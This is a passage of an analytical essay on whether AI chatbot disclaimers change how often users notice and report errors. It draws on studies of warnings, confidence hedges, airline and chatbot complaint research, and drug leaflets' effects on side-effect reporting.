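The test closest to a real footer is a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in which medical students used ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. Only some students saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes". According to the review, the warning did not change how much students followed ChatGPT's advice. The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of all the measures it covers, though they are among the easiest for organisations to adopt.

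One explanation is that people don't read such warnings, but a study of writing assistants suggests that reading them may not be enough. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. In a first study, readers judged the writers to be more politically extreme when they read the AI-assisted text than when they read the writers' own text. Most writers had said they did not want this.

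The researchers ran a second study with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Depending on the group, the pop-up warned of effects that writers disliked ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), described effects they welcomed, such as clearer writing, or did both. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups changed either figure significantly.

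These writers could hardly have missed the warning, and they could compare the AI's paragraph with one they had just written. But the pop-ups were not about factual errors. A writer may have noticed that the AI's paragraph sounded more extreme and kept it because it was also clearer. In that case, the warning failed to change the writer's choice even though the writer had seen the fault. Röttger and colleagues conclude that measures aimed at users cannot stop these distortions from spreading, which is a broad claim to base on one kind of pop-up.

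The writing study ended before anyone had an error to complain about, so a disclaimer that didn't change participants' choices could still have a later effect on r.

In *Always Check Important Information!*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle report three experiments on what people thought of scientific information written by AI. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived its author. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none, but longer notices about the AI's strengths or its limitations both raised credibility ratings.

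Perhaps a notice about limitations makes a text seem more credible because readers take the candour as a sign that the source is honest. This could discourage checking, since people have less reason to check a source they consider honest. But these experiments measured impressions, and a reader can find a text credible and still look up an important fact.

Even an explanation of why AI makes mistakes may not help people resist a particular falsehood. In an experiment reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), people read a misleading article written by AI, some after learning that AI systems train on potentially biased human data and sometimes fabricate information. According to the review, this explanation lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce how much they relied on the article's misleading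 claims when reasoning about its subject.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, came closer to measuring whether people check answers. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 invented chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven answers included a disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion for answers with a disclaimer, and 41% to 89% for those without.

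The overlap is large, but this is weak evidence either way. Everyone saw the same answers in the same order, the disclaimers varied in wording, and the answers differed in accuracy, tone and seriousness. Only one of the five inaccurate answers had a disclaimer. That answer told the user to ignore heartburn because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and 77% of participants disagreed that it was accurate, more than for any other answer. They may have doubted it more because of the sweeping claim than because of the disclaimer.

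The study is more useful for indicating how much n, the chance that a user notices an error, varies between errors. Between 42% and 77% of participants disagreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate, depending on the answer. When the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration, 42% disagreed that the advice was accurate and 36% thought it was. The researchers had asked participants to judge accuracy, so people using a chatbot for their own purposes might notice fewer errors.

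### Hedges and other cues about a particular answer

Hedges that match a model's internal confidence can help users decide which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared language models' confidence in their answers, measured by the models' internal probabilities, with how likely people thought the answers were to be right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that the two differed systematically. When the researchers matched the wording of the models' explanations to their internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

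Suppose a chatbot is 95% confident about one train time and 50% confident about another, but states both in the same firm tone. A traveller has no reason to check the second more carefully than the first. If the chatbot adds "I'm not sure this timetable is current" only to the second, the traveller can check just the answer that is more likely to be wrong. A hedge used this way could raise n without making people suspicious of correct answers. It would not help users catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

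The doubt also has to be plain enough for users to notice. Denecke and Gabarron asked participants whether each chatbot answer sounded confident. On a seven-point scale, answers written to sound confident averaged about 4.9 and answers written to sound tentative about 5.0. Users may not read a "probably" in the middle of a sentence as doubt. The averages are only suggestive because the two sets of answers also differed in content, but they fit Denecke and Gabarron's view that uncertainty needs a more explicit signal.

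Sources can also help by making answers easier to check. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Such an explanation can make a wrong answer seem complete without giving the user a way to check it.

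Some evidence also supports warning users about where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of an AI's typical failures in three kinds of task. According to the review, the descriptions helped people detect errors and make better decisions about when to rely on the AI. A developer can write such a description only after finding the pattern of failures, and error reports are one way to find it. Fewer reports could therefore make later warnings less useful.

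### Repeated warnings

People who use a chatbot every day see its footer far more often than participants in these experiments saw a warning, so footers may have less effect than the laboratory warnings because of habituation. *The Transparency Trap* reports evidence of a similar effect, which it calls "banner blindness", but its data do not support the claim.

The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who each read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Each text had either no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The averages were 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 for small text, 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for the banner. Placement had no statistically significant effect.

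The first of these averages shows a problem with the question, because people who had seen no disclaimer still reported that it had influenced them moderately. The case for banner blindness depends on the texts about AI, where the average was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without any disclaimer.

The paper's title, which states that disclaimers "create overconfidence", is equally hard to justify. Its main support is a handful of written comments, including one from a participant who trusted the AI more because it seemed aware of its limits. Participants trusted the texts about AI slightly less than the medical ones. The comments fit the higher credibility ratings in Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's third experiment, but they don't show that disclaimers generally make people overconfident.

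The other experiments were too short to show whether users get used to disclaimers and stop responding to them. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before a task that took about 14 minutes. Students in the database course saw reminders during a single assignment, and Bo and colleagues caution that the effect may wear off. To measure habituation, researchers would have to follow the same users from their first answer to their hundredth. Until someone does, the laboratory results are better read as estimates for new users than for people who have had the footer on their screens for a year.

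Users may also check less because most checks find no error, even if they still read and believe the footer. If 2% of answers are wrong, as in the earlier example, someone who checks every answer will find about one error in 50 checks. They may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the time, and n will fall. As models improve, checks will find even fewer errors, so n could fall further.

### What people say about checking

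One respondent to the May 2025 survey by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute described this change in their own behaviour. They had checked AI results at first but had "become more trusting" after using the tool for some time. The survey covered 1,503 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and income.

Kelley and colleagues found that 70% of respondents thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, 18% thought it rarely did, and 2% thought it never did. Opinions did not differ reliably between AI users and non-users. This supports Joshua Gans's argument that a footer mostly repeats what people already believe, at least when it says only that AI can be wrong.

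The survey also included an open question asking whether people checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 valid answers, 75% described checking at least some of the time, and 13% said they always checked. A quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the result with other sources. About 24% described checking rarely or never, for instance because the task was unimportant or because checking would take up the time they used AI to save.

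The 75% figure likely overstates how much people check. It is self-reported, and the question may have made checking seem like the responsible thing to do. It also includes people who check only occasionally. Someone who checks one answer in twenty counts toward the 75% but would catch few of the errors they receive.

The survey also doesn't show that disclaimers cause people to check. Kelley and colleagues list reasons for checking that include mistakes people had seen before, distrust of a new technology, employers' rules and the fear of looking stupid. They don't list on-screen notices, though some people may have learned from one that AI makes mistakes. About 11% of the survey responses described checking when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what the person already knew. The researchers point out that this habit will miss plausible-looking errors, which are also the errors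 for which a warning would be most useful.

In another part of the survey, people highlighted words they liked or found helpful in sample notices, and words they disliked. Likes outnumbered dislikes by about 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by about 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". People also responded well to invitations to give feedback and to statements that feedback improves the product. Some asked how to check answers quickly or which topics were most error-prone.

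These ratings show which notices people like, but not which ones they act on. Nobody in the survey was shown a wrong answer or given a button for reporting one. The survey therefore gives developers a reason to try inviting users to report errors, but no estimate of how many reports they would get.

Without being asked, some students in the database course said they wanted to know whether other people had found mistakes in the tutor's answers. One suggested letting students rate the answers so that the ratings could improve the tutor. Another wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". These students had just used an unreliable tool for graded work, and their requests suggest that some users would like to report the errors they find but don't accept that finding them is their job.

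### Why some notices work better than others

Being able to check an answer easily seems to matter more to users than having seen a warning. In the tissue experiments, the picture beside the AI's label contained the evidence, so people could correct the label by looking again. A medical student who reads that ChatGPT can make mistakes still has to work out whether a particular diagnosis is wrong, and sources help because they make that quicker.

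Specific notices also have an advantage over general ones because they show users where to look. But a notice can identify a type of fault and still leave users unable to act on it. The pop-up in the writing study named a particular distortion but did not mark the sentences responsible or show writers a more moderate alternative.

The evidence on timing is less consistent. A warning just before a task helped in one of Vicente and Matute's two tests of the general wording, and reminders in each answer may have helped the database students. Röttger and colleagues placed their pop-ups immediately before each decision and found no effect. Good timing probably makes people more likely to read a notice, but it can't make up for a notice that gives them nothing to do.

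A reminder at the end of an answer is harder to skip than a line under the chat window, but the classroom experiment compared a reminder with no reminder, not one placement with another. Timing, specificity and placement may explain the pattern of results across the experiments, but no one has measured their effects separately, and the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and types of error.

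A line in the answer stating that the timetable dates from March, with a link to the current one, would be more useful to the traveller than "AI can make mistakes". The traveller could then find the error in a few seconds. To write that line, the chatbot's maker would need a system that tracks where each answer came from and how old the source is. A standing footer needs no such system, but on the present evidence it probably raises n only slightly, if at all, among people who have used the product for a while.

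## Whether people warned of a failure complain less when it happens

A disclaimer can also affect whether users report an error they have noticed, and so the reporting rate, r. Researchers have tested advance warnings on airline passengers waiting for their bags, people using a banking chatbot, and people judging a robot that fetched the wrong drink. Most of these experiments measured how satisfied people were after the failure, or whether they would use the service again, but not whether they complained. Those results are evidence about r only if people who are less annoyed also send fewer reports.

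### How expectations and blame lead to complaints

The idea that a warning prevents complaints by lowering expectations comes from expectation-disconfirmation theory. *Variations in Consumer Postpurchase Responses* (Halstead, 1990) reviews research on the theory, much of which builds on a 1980 model by the marketing researcher Richard Oliver. According to the theory, customers compare a product's performance with what they expected. They are satisfied if it does at least as well as expected, but if it does worse, they are dissatisfied and more likely to complain.

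Expectations also affect satisfaction directly, however. In most of the studies Halstead reviews, people who expected more of a product ended up more satisfied with it, perhaps because what they expected coloured what they saw. A simplified equation combines the two effects:

S = a × E + b × (P − E)

Here S is satisfaction, E is the performance the customer expected, and P is the performance they think they got. The number a measures how strongly the expectation itself colours the judgement, and b measures how much the gap matters. Collecting the terms in E gives:

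S = b × P + (a − b) × E

Lowering expectations therefore raises satisfaction after a given failure only if b is larger than a. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, lowering E by one point raises S by 0.3 points. Halstead reports that the gap usually had the larger effect, which suggests that a warning will usually reduce disappointment, though by less than the effect of the gap alone.

A warning can also change whom people blame. According to attribution theory, people's response to a failure depends on what they think caused it. In the research Halstead reviews, people who blame the seller or maker are more dissatisfied and complain more. A disclaimer that shifts blame to users could therefore reduce reports even if it doesn't lower their expectations.

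### Complaints about carpets and flights

Halstead also ran a telephone survey of 404 buyers of a nationally advertised carpet, 196 of whom had complained to the manufacturer. Complainers recalled higher expectations than other buyers, averaging 10.58 against 9.98 on a scale that ran up to 12. This fits the theory, but Halstead asked about expectations only after people had lived with the carpet. Halstead had predicted the difference partly because people who have complained may want to justify complaining, and so remember having expected more.

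The difference also shrinks among buyers who were similarly happy with the carpet. Among satisfied buyers, those who had complained averaged 10.24 and those who had not averaged 9.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recalled expectations seem to be related more to dissatisfaction than to complaining itself.

Airline records come closer to measuring r because they contain actual complaints. *The Effect of Service Quality and Expectations on Customer Complaints* (Forbes, 2008) used US airline data and found that, for the same actual quality of service, higher expected quality led to more complaints. *Service Quality, Passenger Expectations and Profitability in the Chinese Airline Industry* (2018) reports the same pattern for punctuality at six large Chinese airlines. Passengers almost always notice when a flight is late, so the noticing rate, n, is close to 100%, and a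 difference in complaints at the same level of punctuality mostly reflects r.

Neither study tested a warning, though. Passengers can form expectations from an airline's record, fares and advertising, and a single line of text may affect those expectations much less than these do. Passengers who expect good service may also complain more readily for other reasons, such as having paid more.

Blame may also matter. According to Walton College's *Soaring Expectations*, when advertising had raised passengers' expectations, their ratings fell further if the airline bumped them from a flight, but not if the flight was late or the airline mishandled their bags. Perhaps this is because passengers don't blame an airline for things outside its control. A chatbot's false statement is more like being bumped than like a storm delay, because passengers and users can see that the company's own system was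 at fault.

### A warning about slow baggage

In *Don't try harder*, Mikolon, Quaiser and Wieseke tested an inoculation message on customers of a large European airline. Such a message warns people of a possible failure in order to soften their reaction to it. The method comes from persuasion research in the early 1960s, when the psychologist William McGuire exposed people to weak arguments against their beliefs so that they would resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

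The researchers e-mailed customers seven days before they flew to a summer destination where the airline expected long waits for baggage. The e-mail asked how satisfied they were with past waiting times. Most customers then read a message that mentioned the airline's service awards, warned that "long waiting times at the baggage claim cannot be eliminated completely", and said the airline was working with the airport to shorten them. A longer version added that people often blame the airline, although "the baggage handling system is managed by the airport". A control group got no message.

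The day after their last flight, customers rated their satisfaction with the waiting time on a scale of 1 to 7 and said whether the wait had been too long. The last column of the table covers only customers who said it had been too long.

| Message | Customers | Said the wait was too long | Satisfaction after a long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 81 (34%) | 3.45 |
| Warning and reassurance | 541 | 182 (34%) | 3.80 |
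| The same, plus the airport's role | 478 | 170 (36%) | 4.10 |

Both messages softened the reaction to a long wait. Among customers who got no message, satisfaction was about 1.8 points lower for those who had a long wait. The basic message offset roughly a fifth of that drop, and the longer one a little over a third. The effect of the basic message is barely statistically significant, the effect of the longer one is clearer, and the difference between the two is also significant. Among customers who did not have a long wait, satisfaction averaged 5.17 with a message and 5.25 without, so the warning did no detectable harm.

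Blame explains these results better than lowered expectations do. If the warning had lowered expectations, customers whose bags came promptly should have been pleasantly surprised and given higher ratings, but their ratings were no higher. Mentioning the airport's role nearly doubled the warning's effect. A footer such as "double-check it" instead makes the user responsible, and users may accept that less readily than passengers accept that an airport is slow.

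About a third of customers in each group thought the wait was too long, so warned customers recognised the failure about as often as the others. The warning changed how they felt about it afterwards. If disclaimers work the same way, n would not change, and any loss of reports would come from a fall in r.

Neither message had a significant effect on customers with a strong interest in air travel, perhaps because the messages told them nothing new. If the people who report AI errors are mostly keen users who already know that chatbots make mistakes, a disclaimer may not affect them much either. Mikolon and colleagues did not measure complaints. They asked customers who had waited too long how angry they were, but used the answers to adjust the satisfaction figures and did not report whether the warning made them less angry.

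*Guarantee or inoculate?* (Ma and Sun, 2024) compared inoculation messages with service guarantees in three experiments with 1,203 people. Both softened the consequences of a failure, especially when the failure was specific. A disclaimer footer that names no particular failure might therefore soften reactions less than the message about baggage did.

Guarantees and warnings may have similar effects on satisfaction but opposite effects on reports, because a customer who claims on a guarantee has to tell the company what went wrong. Halstead cites a 1977 study in which the best predictor of complaining was the belief that a store would fix the problem, and suggests that generous warranties lead to more complaints. A company can therefore have both more satisfied customers and more complaints.

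### Warnings from chatbots and robots

*Immunizing with information* (Weiler, Matt and Hess, 2021) reports an experiment that tested inoculation messages on 558 people in the UK using a banking chatbot. Participants used it to check a balance, transfer money and find out when a credit card bill was due. The researchers made the chatbot fail the third task by answering every attempt with a line such as "Sorry, I didn't get that". Participants believed that three more tasks would follow, each worth 26 pence, and chose whether to do them with the chatbot or on the bank's website.

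Four of the five groups had read a warning that began "Our chatbot isn't perfect." It then said that the chatbot was not inferior and that the chatbot currently understood "60%", "a lot", "98%" or "almost all" of users' commands, depending on the group. It ended with a request to rephrase and try again in case of difficulty. The fifth group read no warning.

None of the four messages had a significant effect of its own on whether people abandoned the chatbot. The estimated odds of abandoning it were between 0.98 and 1.24 times the odds without a message. This analysis held constant what people thought of the chatbot after the failure, so it would miss any effect a message had by changing those opinions.

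Weiler and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from two other results, that admitting to low performance made users less likely to leave. People who thought the chatbot had performed well were less likely to leave, and this link was stronger among those who had read "60%". People who trusted the chatbot were also less likely to leave, and this link was stronger among those who had read "a lot".

But a stronger link can mean that people with a low opinion of the chatbot became more likely to leave, or that people with a high opinion became more likely to stay, so it doesn't show that the warning kept more users overall. These were also the only two significant results out of eight such tests, one of them barely (p = .049).

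The researchers also excluded 296 people who did not finish or who failed checks on whether they had taken in the instructions and the message. The results therefore describe people who had read the warning, unlike many users of a product that puts its disclaimer in a footer.

*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) asked 317 people to judge a story about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks a robot to fetch a Coke. In most versions the robot brings a Sprite, and in some of these it first warns Chris that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas". This warning was about one task, so it was closer to a hedge than to a disclaimer.

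On five-point scales, participants who read the warning trusted the robot more (3.01 against 2.73) and thought it more competent (3.27 against 3.03). But they rated Chris's satisfaction only slightly higher (2.52 against 2.33), a difference that was not significant at the 5% level, and Chris's willingness to use the service again almost the same (2.97 against 2.94). The warning did little to make up for the wrong drink, since satisfaction averaged 4.64 when the robot brought the right one. Participants were imagining how someone else would feel, and people may be more annoyed by an error that wastes their own time.

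Even an exact warning may not lower expectations very far. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in e-mails and was right only half the time. In their first experiment, which recruited 150 people, some participants saw a dial stating that the assistant was 50% accurate. They estimated its accuracy at roughly 68% on average, compared with 79% among participants who had not seen the dial. A short demonstration came before the dial, and people may have trusted the demonstration more than the stated number.

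In a second experiment, 400 people each handled 20 e-mails with the assistant's help. Some had first seen the dial, examples of how the assistant made its decisions, or a slider for adjusting the assistant. They accepted the assistant about as readily as people who had seen none of these (5.40 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale, not a significant difference). Kocielnik and colleagues report a benefit only for a version of the assistant that made few false alarms but missed many requests.

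The kind of error made a clearer difference. Acceptance averaged 5.65 when the assistant mostly raised false alarms and 5.12 when it mostly missed requests, although it made the same number of errors each time. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that false alarms took less work to correct. Users may react more to the trouble an error causes than to whether anyone warned them about it.

### From milder dissatisfaction to fewer reports

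The experiments suggest that a warning can make people who have read it react less negatively to a failure, though usually only slightly. How much that would reduce reports depends on how closely complaining follows dissatisfaction, and the two are only loosely related. Halstead cites studies in which dissatisfaction explained only about 15% of the variation in complaining (a correlation of about 0.39).

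A rough calculation suggests that a small change in how people feel on average could noticeably reduce r, since few users report errors to begin with. Judging by the standard errors that Mikolon and colleagues report, their basic message raised satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying that by 0.39 gives a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations in people's tendency to complain. Suppose this tendency follows a bell curve, and only the top 1% of users report an error they have noticed. Moving the curve down by 0.1 standard deviations would cut r from 1% to about 0.76%, and the 60 daily reports in the earlier example would fall to about 46.

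This calculation assumes that the correlation between dissatisfaction and complaining is entirely due to dissatisfaction causing complaints, and that a warning affects everyone equally. It probably overstates the effect of a footer, which is shorter than the airline's message and easier to ignore. But it leaves out any effect that doesn't depend on satisfaction, such as a warning leading users to believe the company already knows about the error.

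Dissatisfaction and complaining are only loosely linked, partly because satisfied customers complain too. In the carpet survey, 72 of the 196 people who complained were satisfied with their carpet. Halstead's review suggests that satisfied customers may complain about minor faults, or because they worry about how well the product will last. People also complain to help other customers or the company, and some users of AI products give feedback for similar reasons. A warning that reduces disappointment gives these people no reason to stop complaining.

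Many dissatisfied people never complain. Halstead points out that earlier research often found silent customers to be the largest group, although only five of the 129 dissatisfied carpet buyers had not complained to the manufacturer. The carpet was expensive, its advertising had promised a lot, and buyers could complain by calling a free number. Halstead also quotes an argument that someone can be as dissatisfied with a ballpoint pen as with an expensive product and still not complain about the pen. Most wrong chatbot answers are more like the pen, so r may depend more on how much an error matters to the user than on how disappointed they are.

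Complaining about a carpet could also bring free cleaning or a replacement, and 104 of the complainers had received a new carpet. Someone who reports a wrong train time usually gets nothing. Annoyance and a wish to help therefore probably motivate a larger share of AI error reports than of carpet complaints. A warning should reduce only the annoyance. A developer who doesn't know how many reports come from annoyed users can't work out from satisfaction ratings how many reports a disclaimer will prevent.

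### Users who leave without reporting

Disappointed users can also stop using a product without telling anyone why. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* advises designers to explain how often an AI system may make mistakes, because unrealistic expectations can lead people to abandon it. Users who leave report no further errors, so a warning that kept them could preserve reports even if it made each user less likely to report any one error.

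Suppose a user who stayed all year would notice m errors, and has a probability q of leaving after each one. The expected number of errors they notice before leaving or reaching the end of the year is:

(1 − (1 − q)^m) / q

With m = 10 and q = 5%, this comes to 8.0 noticed errors. If a warning lowered q to 2%, the number would rise to 9.1, and r could fall by about 12% before the developer received fewer reports. If leaving were more common and the warning lowered q from 20% to 10%, the number would rise from 4.5 to 6.5, and r could fall by about 31%. These values are illustrative and assume that people who leave are as likely to report errors as people who stay. If the users who leave are the angriest and would have sent the most reports, keeping them would yield more reports than estimated here.

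However, the evidence that warnings help retain users is weak. Weiler and colleagues found no clear overall effect on whether people left the chatbot, and the robot's warning did not make participants think Chris would be more willing to return. Better retention could make up for a fall in r, but based on these experiments, developers have little reason to count on it.

### Users who blame themselves

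Users who ignored the advice to double-check may blame themselves for an error. Lea Dunn and Darren Dahl studied how complaining affects people who blame themselves for a product's failure, in experiments described in the University of British Columbia's *Inviting customer complaints can kill business, study finds* (2012). Participants tried to make an "award-winning smoothie" with food processors chosen for their poor quality. The researchers led half of them to think the failure was their own fault and told the other half the machine had probably malfunctioned. Some participants then had a chance to complain.

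People who blamed themselves rated the machine lower if they could complain than if they could not (3.29 against 4.31 on a nine-point scale), while people who blamed the machine rated it higher if they could complain (4.02 against 3). Dahl's explanation is that people who feel partly responsible for a failure shift the blame to the product when they complain about it.

The researchers decided who had a chance to complain, so the results don't show whether people who blame themselves complain less when the choice is theirs. The results do suggest that self-blame can fade once someone invites a complaint. The office workers in Don Norman's example also described their problem when asked.

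Dunn and Dahl's results also give companies a reason not to ask users for error reports. If a footer leaves users to check the answers, a prompt to report errors may bring in useful reports but leave the people who send them liking the product less. In a further experiment, people who blamed themselves gave higher ratings after complaining if they had been reassured about their own competence (5.22 against 3.36). A feedback prompt might have a similar effect if it said plainly that the chatbot made the mistake.

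## What drug leaflets show about reporting known side effects

Medicines offer the closest comparison with AI disclaimers. A patient who reads in the leaflet that a medicine may cause dizziness, and then feels dizzy after taking it, can decide whether to tell anyone. Regulators rely partly on spontaneous reports, in which patients and clinicians volunteer suspected side effects, because trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every harm. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of these reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database at more than seven million. Drug research can therefore draw on records of what people actually reported, which the experiments on airline baggage and banking chatbots could not.

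The formula for error reports also applies to side effects. N becomes the number of people taking a medicine, e the share who have a side effect, n the share of those people who recognise it as a side effect, and r the share of those who then report it. A leaflet might lower r, because patients see no point in reporting something the maker has already listed. It might also raise n, because patients who have read about a symptom are more likely to connect it with the medicine.

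### Patients who had read about the side effect

The most direct evidence that warnings deter reports comes from South Africa. In *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa*, Ncube, Lubbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 350 adults recruited through articles on two news websites in 2023. Of the 203 who had experienced a harmful event, mostly after taking a medicine, 59% had reported it. The researchers asked those who had not whether they agreed with each of a list of possible reasons for not reporting. The table gives the share who agreed.

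| Reason for not reporting | Lay people (58) | Health workers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed the side effect would go away after stopping the medicine | 83% | 75% |
| Did not know where to report | 78% | 50% |
| Had read that the event was a side effect | 72% | 75% |
| Did not know that it had to be reported | 66% | 25% |
| All medicines have side effects, so there is no need to report | 57% | 65% |
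| Reporting is too difficult | 50% | 60% |
| Did not realise that the medicine was involved | 29% | 10% |

Of the 58 lay people, 42 agreed that having read about the side effect was a reason they didn't report it. People could agree with several reasons, and 45 also said that they didn't know where to report. At least 29 people (42 + 45 − 58) must therefore have given both reasons, and they might not have reported the side effect even without the warning. At most 13 cited the warning but not this other obstacle.

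These numbers give a rough estimate of the effect on r. In the survey, 89 lay people had reported a side effect. If the 13 would also have reported one without the warning, the total would have been 102, so the warning cut it by about 13%. If all 42 would have, the total would have been 131, and the warning cut it by 32%. The effect could also be zero, because people can agree with a reason that didn't affect what they did.

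A comparison with the people who did report would help, but Ncube and colleagues asked the two groups different questions. If 72% of those who reported had also read that the event was a side effect, reading it probably had little effect on whether people reported. The survey also counted telling a doctor as reporting. About 80% of those who reported had done this, and the doctors may have passed nothing on to the regulator.

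Expecting side effects may also lower n. Health workers were less likely than lay people to say they had ever had a harmful event (62% against 74%), and Ncube and colleagues suggest that some had anticipated such events and so did not count them. The shipyard workers similarly took breathing trouble for granted.

Interviews show more about how patients reason. In Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2026), *Consumers’ experiences and perspectives on reporting adverse drug reactions using digital tools*, one of the 14 Australians interviewed said their side effect was already known, so "I didn't feel as if I had to tell anyone". Participants were more inclined to report a side effect if it was severe or rare, if it might endanger others, or if their doctor had not listened to them. This fits the prediction that a warning will discourage reports of ordinary errors more than reports of strange or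 alarming ones.

In *Factors influencing adverse events reporting within the health care system* (2016), Chatio, Aborigo and colleagues interviewed 40 malaria patients and 20 health professionals in northern Ghana. Some patients regarded familiar side effects as normal and put up with them at home. One woman went back to the clinic to complain and was told that the drug was causing the problem and it would pass. She saw no reason to waste her time again, and said that people who heard her story would not go back either.

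Other patients in Ghana did not report side effects because few had received any information about them, and none remembered a health worker asking them to come back if they had one. A 42-year-old woman said that patients would return if the doctor told them to, but no doctor had ever told her to. Long queues and staff who shouted at patients also kept people away. Chatio and colleagues recommend giving patients more information about side effects and asking patients to report any they have.

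### How often people give this reason unprompted

How much prior knowledge matters seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. Dedefo, Lim and colleagues surveyed 544 people for *Consumers' knowledge and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting in Australia* (2024), and 254 of them had experienced a side effect without reporting it. Their main reasons were that it did not seem serious enough (39%) and that they did not know how to report it (35%). Only five people, or 2%, said the side effect was already known, compared with 72% of the lay non-reporters in South Africa.

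However, the Australians had to write this reason in, apparently because the questionnaire did not list it, while the South Africans only had to agree with it, so the 2% is probably too low. Still, prior knowledge was not the most common write-in reason, since 21 Australians wrote that they had assumed a health professional would report the side effect.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2016) also asked South Korean pharmacists whether they agreed with listed reasons why side effects go unreported, in *Predictive Factors of Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions among Community Pharmacists*. Of the 898 pharmacists, 81.5% agreed with the reason that the side effects are "already well-known". More pharmacists agreed with this than with any other reason, but 277 of the 898 had reported side effects themselves.

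Pharmacists who had never reported a side effect were more likely to agree than those who had, but the two groups differed more clearly in the practical obstacles they cited. Pharmacists who said they didn't know how to report had less than a fifth of the odds of having done so, compared with those who didn't cite this obstacle (odds ratio 0.18). Part of that gap exists because anyone who has sent a report has already learned how.

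Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) reviewed 13 studies in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. Ten of the studies mentioned ignorance, such as not knowing that patients could report. The review lists having expected the side effect only among its miscellaneous reasons for not reporting. Six studies mentioned what the review calls complacency, which includes the belief that serious side effects are well documented by the time a medicine goes on sale. This belief is close to the idea that an AI company already knows about its product's errors. In the studies with figures, between 15% and 36% of patients gave reasons the review counts as complacency.

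Together, the surveys suggest that some people don't report a problem because they think it is already known. The surveys don't reliably show how many people do this, and not knowing how to report seems to be at least as large an obstacle.

### Warnings that make people notice side effects

The evidence on the other side comes from trials in which researchers gave people real treatments but told only some of them about the side effects. *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments* (Webster and Rubin, 2019) reviewed 11 such studies. In eight, people who were not told about side effects reported significantly fewer of them. The likely explanation is the nocebo effect, in which people develop or notice symptoms because they have been told to expect them.

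In these trials, "reported" means that participants mentioned a side effect when researchers asked, usually in a questionnaire. They did not have to find a form or decide whether a side effect was worth reporting, so most people who had noticed one probably mentioned it. The trials therefore provide evidence about how many side effects people have and notice (e × n), while the surveys provide evidence about r, so both sets of results can be true.

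The table shows five of the trials. The last column uses the break-even formula to show how far r would have to fall to cancel out the extra side effects people noticed after a warning.

| Drug and side effect | Not told | Told | Fall in r needed to cancel the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finasteride, any sexual side effect | 15.3% | 43.6% | 65% |
| Metoprolol, erectile dysfunction | 13% | 32% | 59% |
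| Atenolol, erectile dysfunction | 15.6% | 31.2% | 50% |
| Dothiepin, any side effect | 51.2% | 71.7% | 29% |
| Amitriptyline, any side effect | 73.9% | 80.9% | 9% |

In the finasteride trial, 107 men took the drug for an enlarged prostate. They knew it as an "X compound of proven efficacy", without its name. One group also learned that it might cause sexual problems, but that these were uncommon. A year later, the men in that group were almost three times as likely as the others to have had such a problem.

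The South African survey implies a fall in r of 13% under one assumption and 32% under another. Neither would cancel the increase in the three trials on sexual side effects, so a leaflet that named these effects could bring in more reports of them. In the two antidepressant trials, neither increase was statistically significant, and a 32% fall in r would cancel both. Most patients on amitriptyline noticed side effects even when they hadn't been warned about them, which left little room for n to rise.

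These comparisons are weak evidence. Webster and Rubin rate the evidence on leaving out side-effect information as very low in quality, and some trials were very small. The atenolol percentages represent five of 32 men and ten of 32. Men may also have been more willing to admit to an embarrassing problem after learning that the drug could cause it.

The trials are also hard to apply to AI because expecting a headache can cause one, but a disclaimer cannot make an AI's answer wrong. Only the part of the nocebo effect that comes from noticing carries over. Three studies in the review come closer to isolating this part. Researchers mentioned to cancer patients that chemotherapy can cause cognitive problems, then asked those who had already had chemotherapy about problems they had experienced. Only one study found that the message increased the problems patients described, by about a third of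 a standard deviation. The warning in these studies could do little except help patients notice or remember problems, and its effect was modest at best.

### What happened to reports after safety alerts

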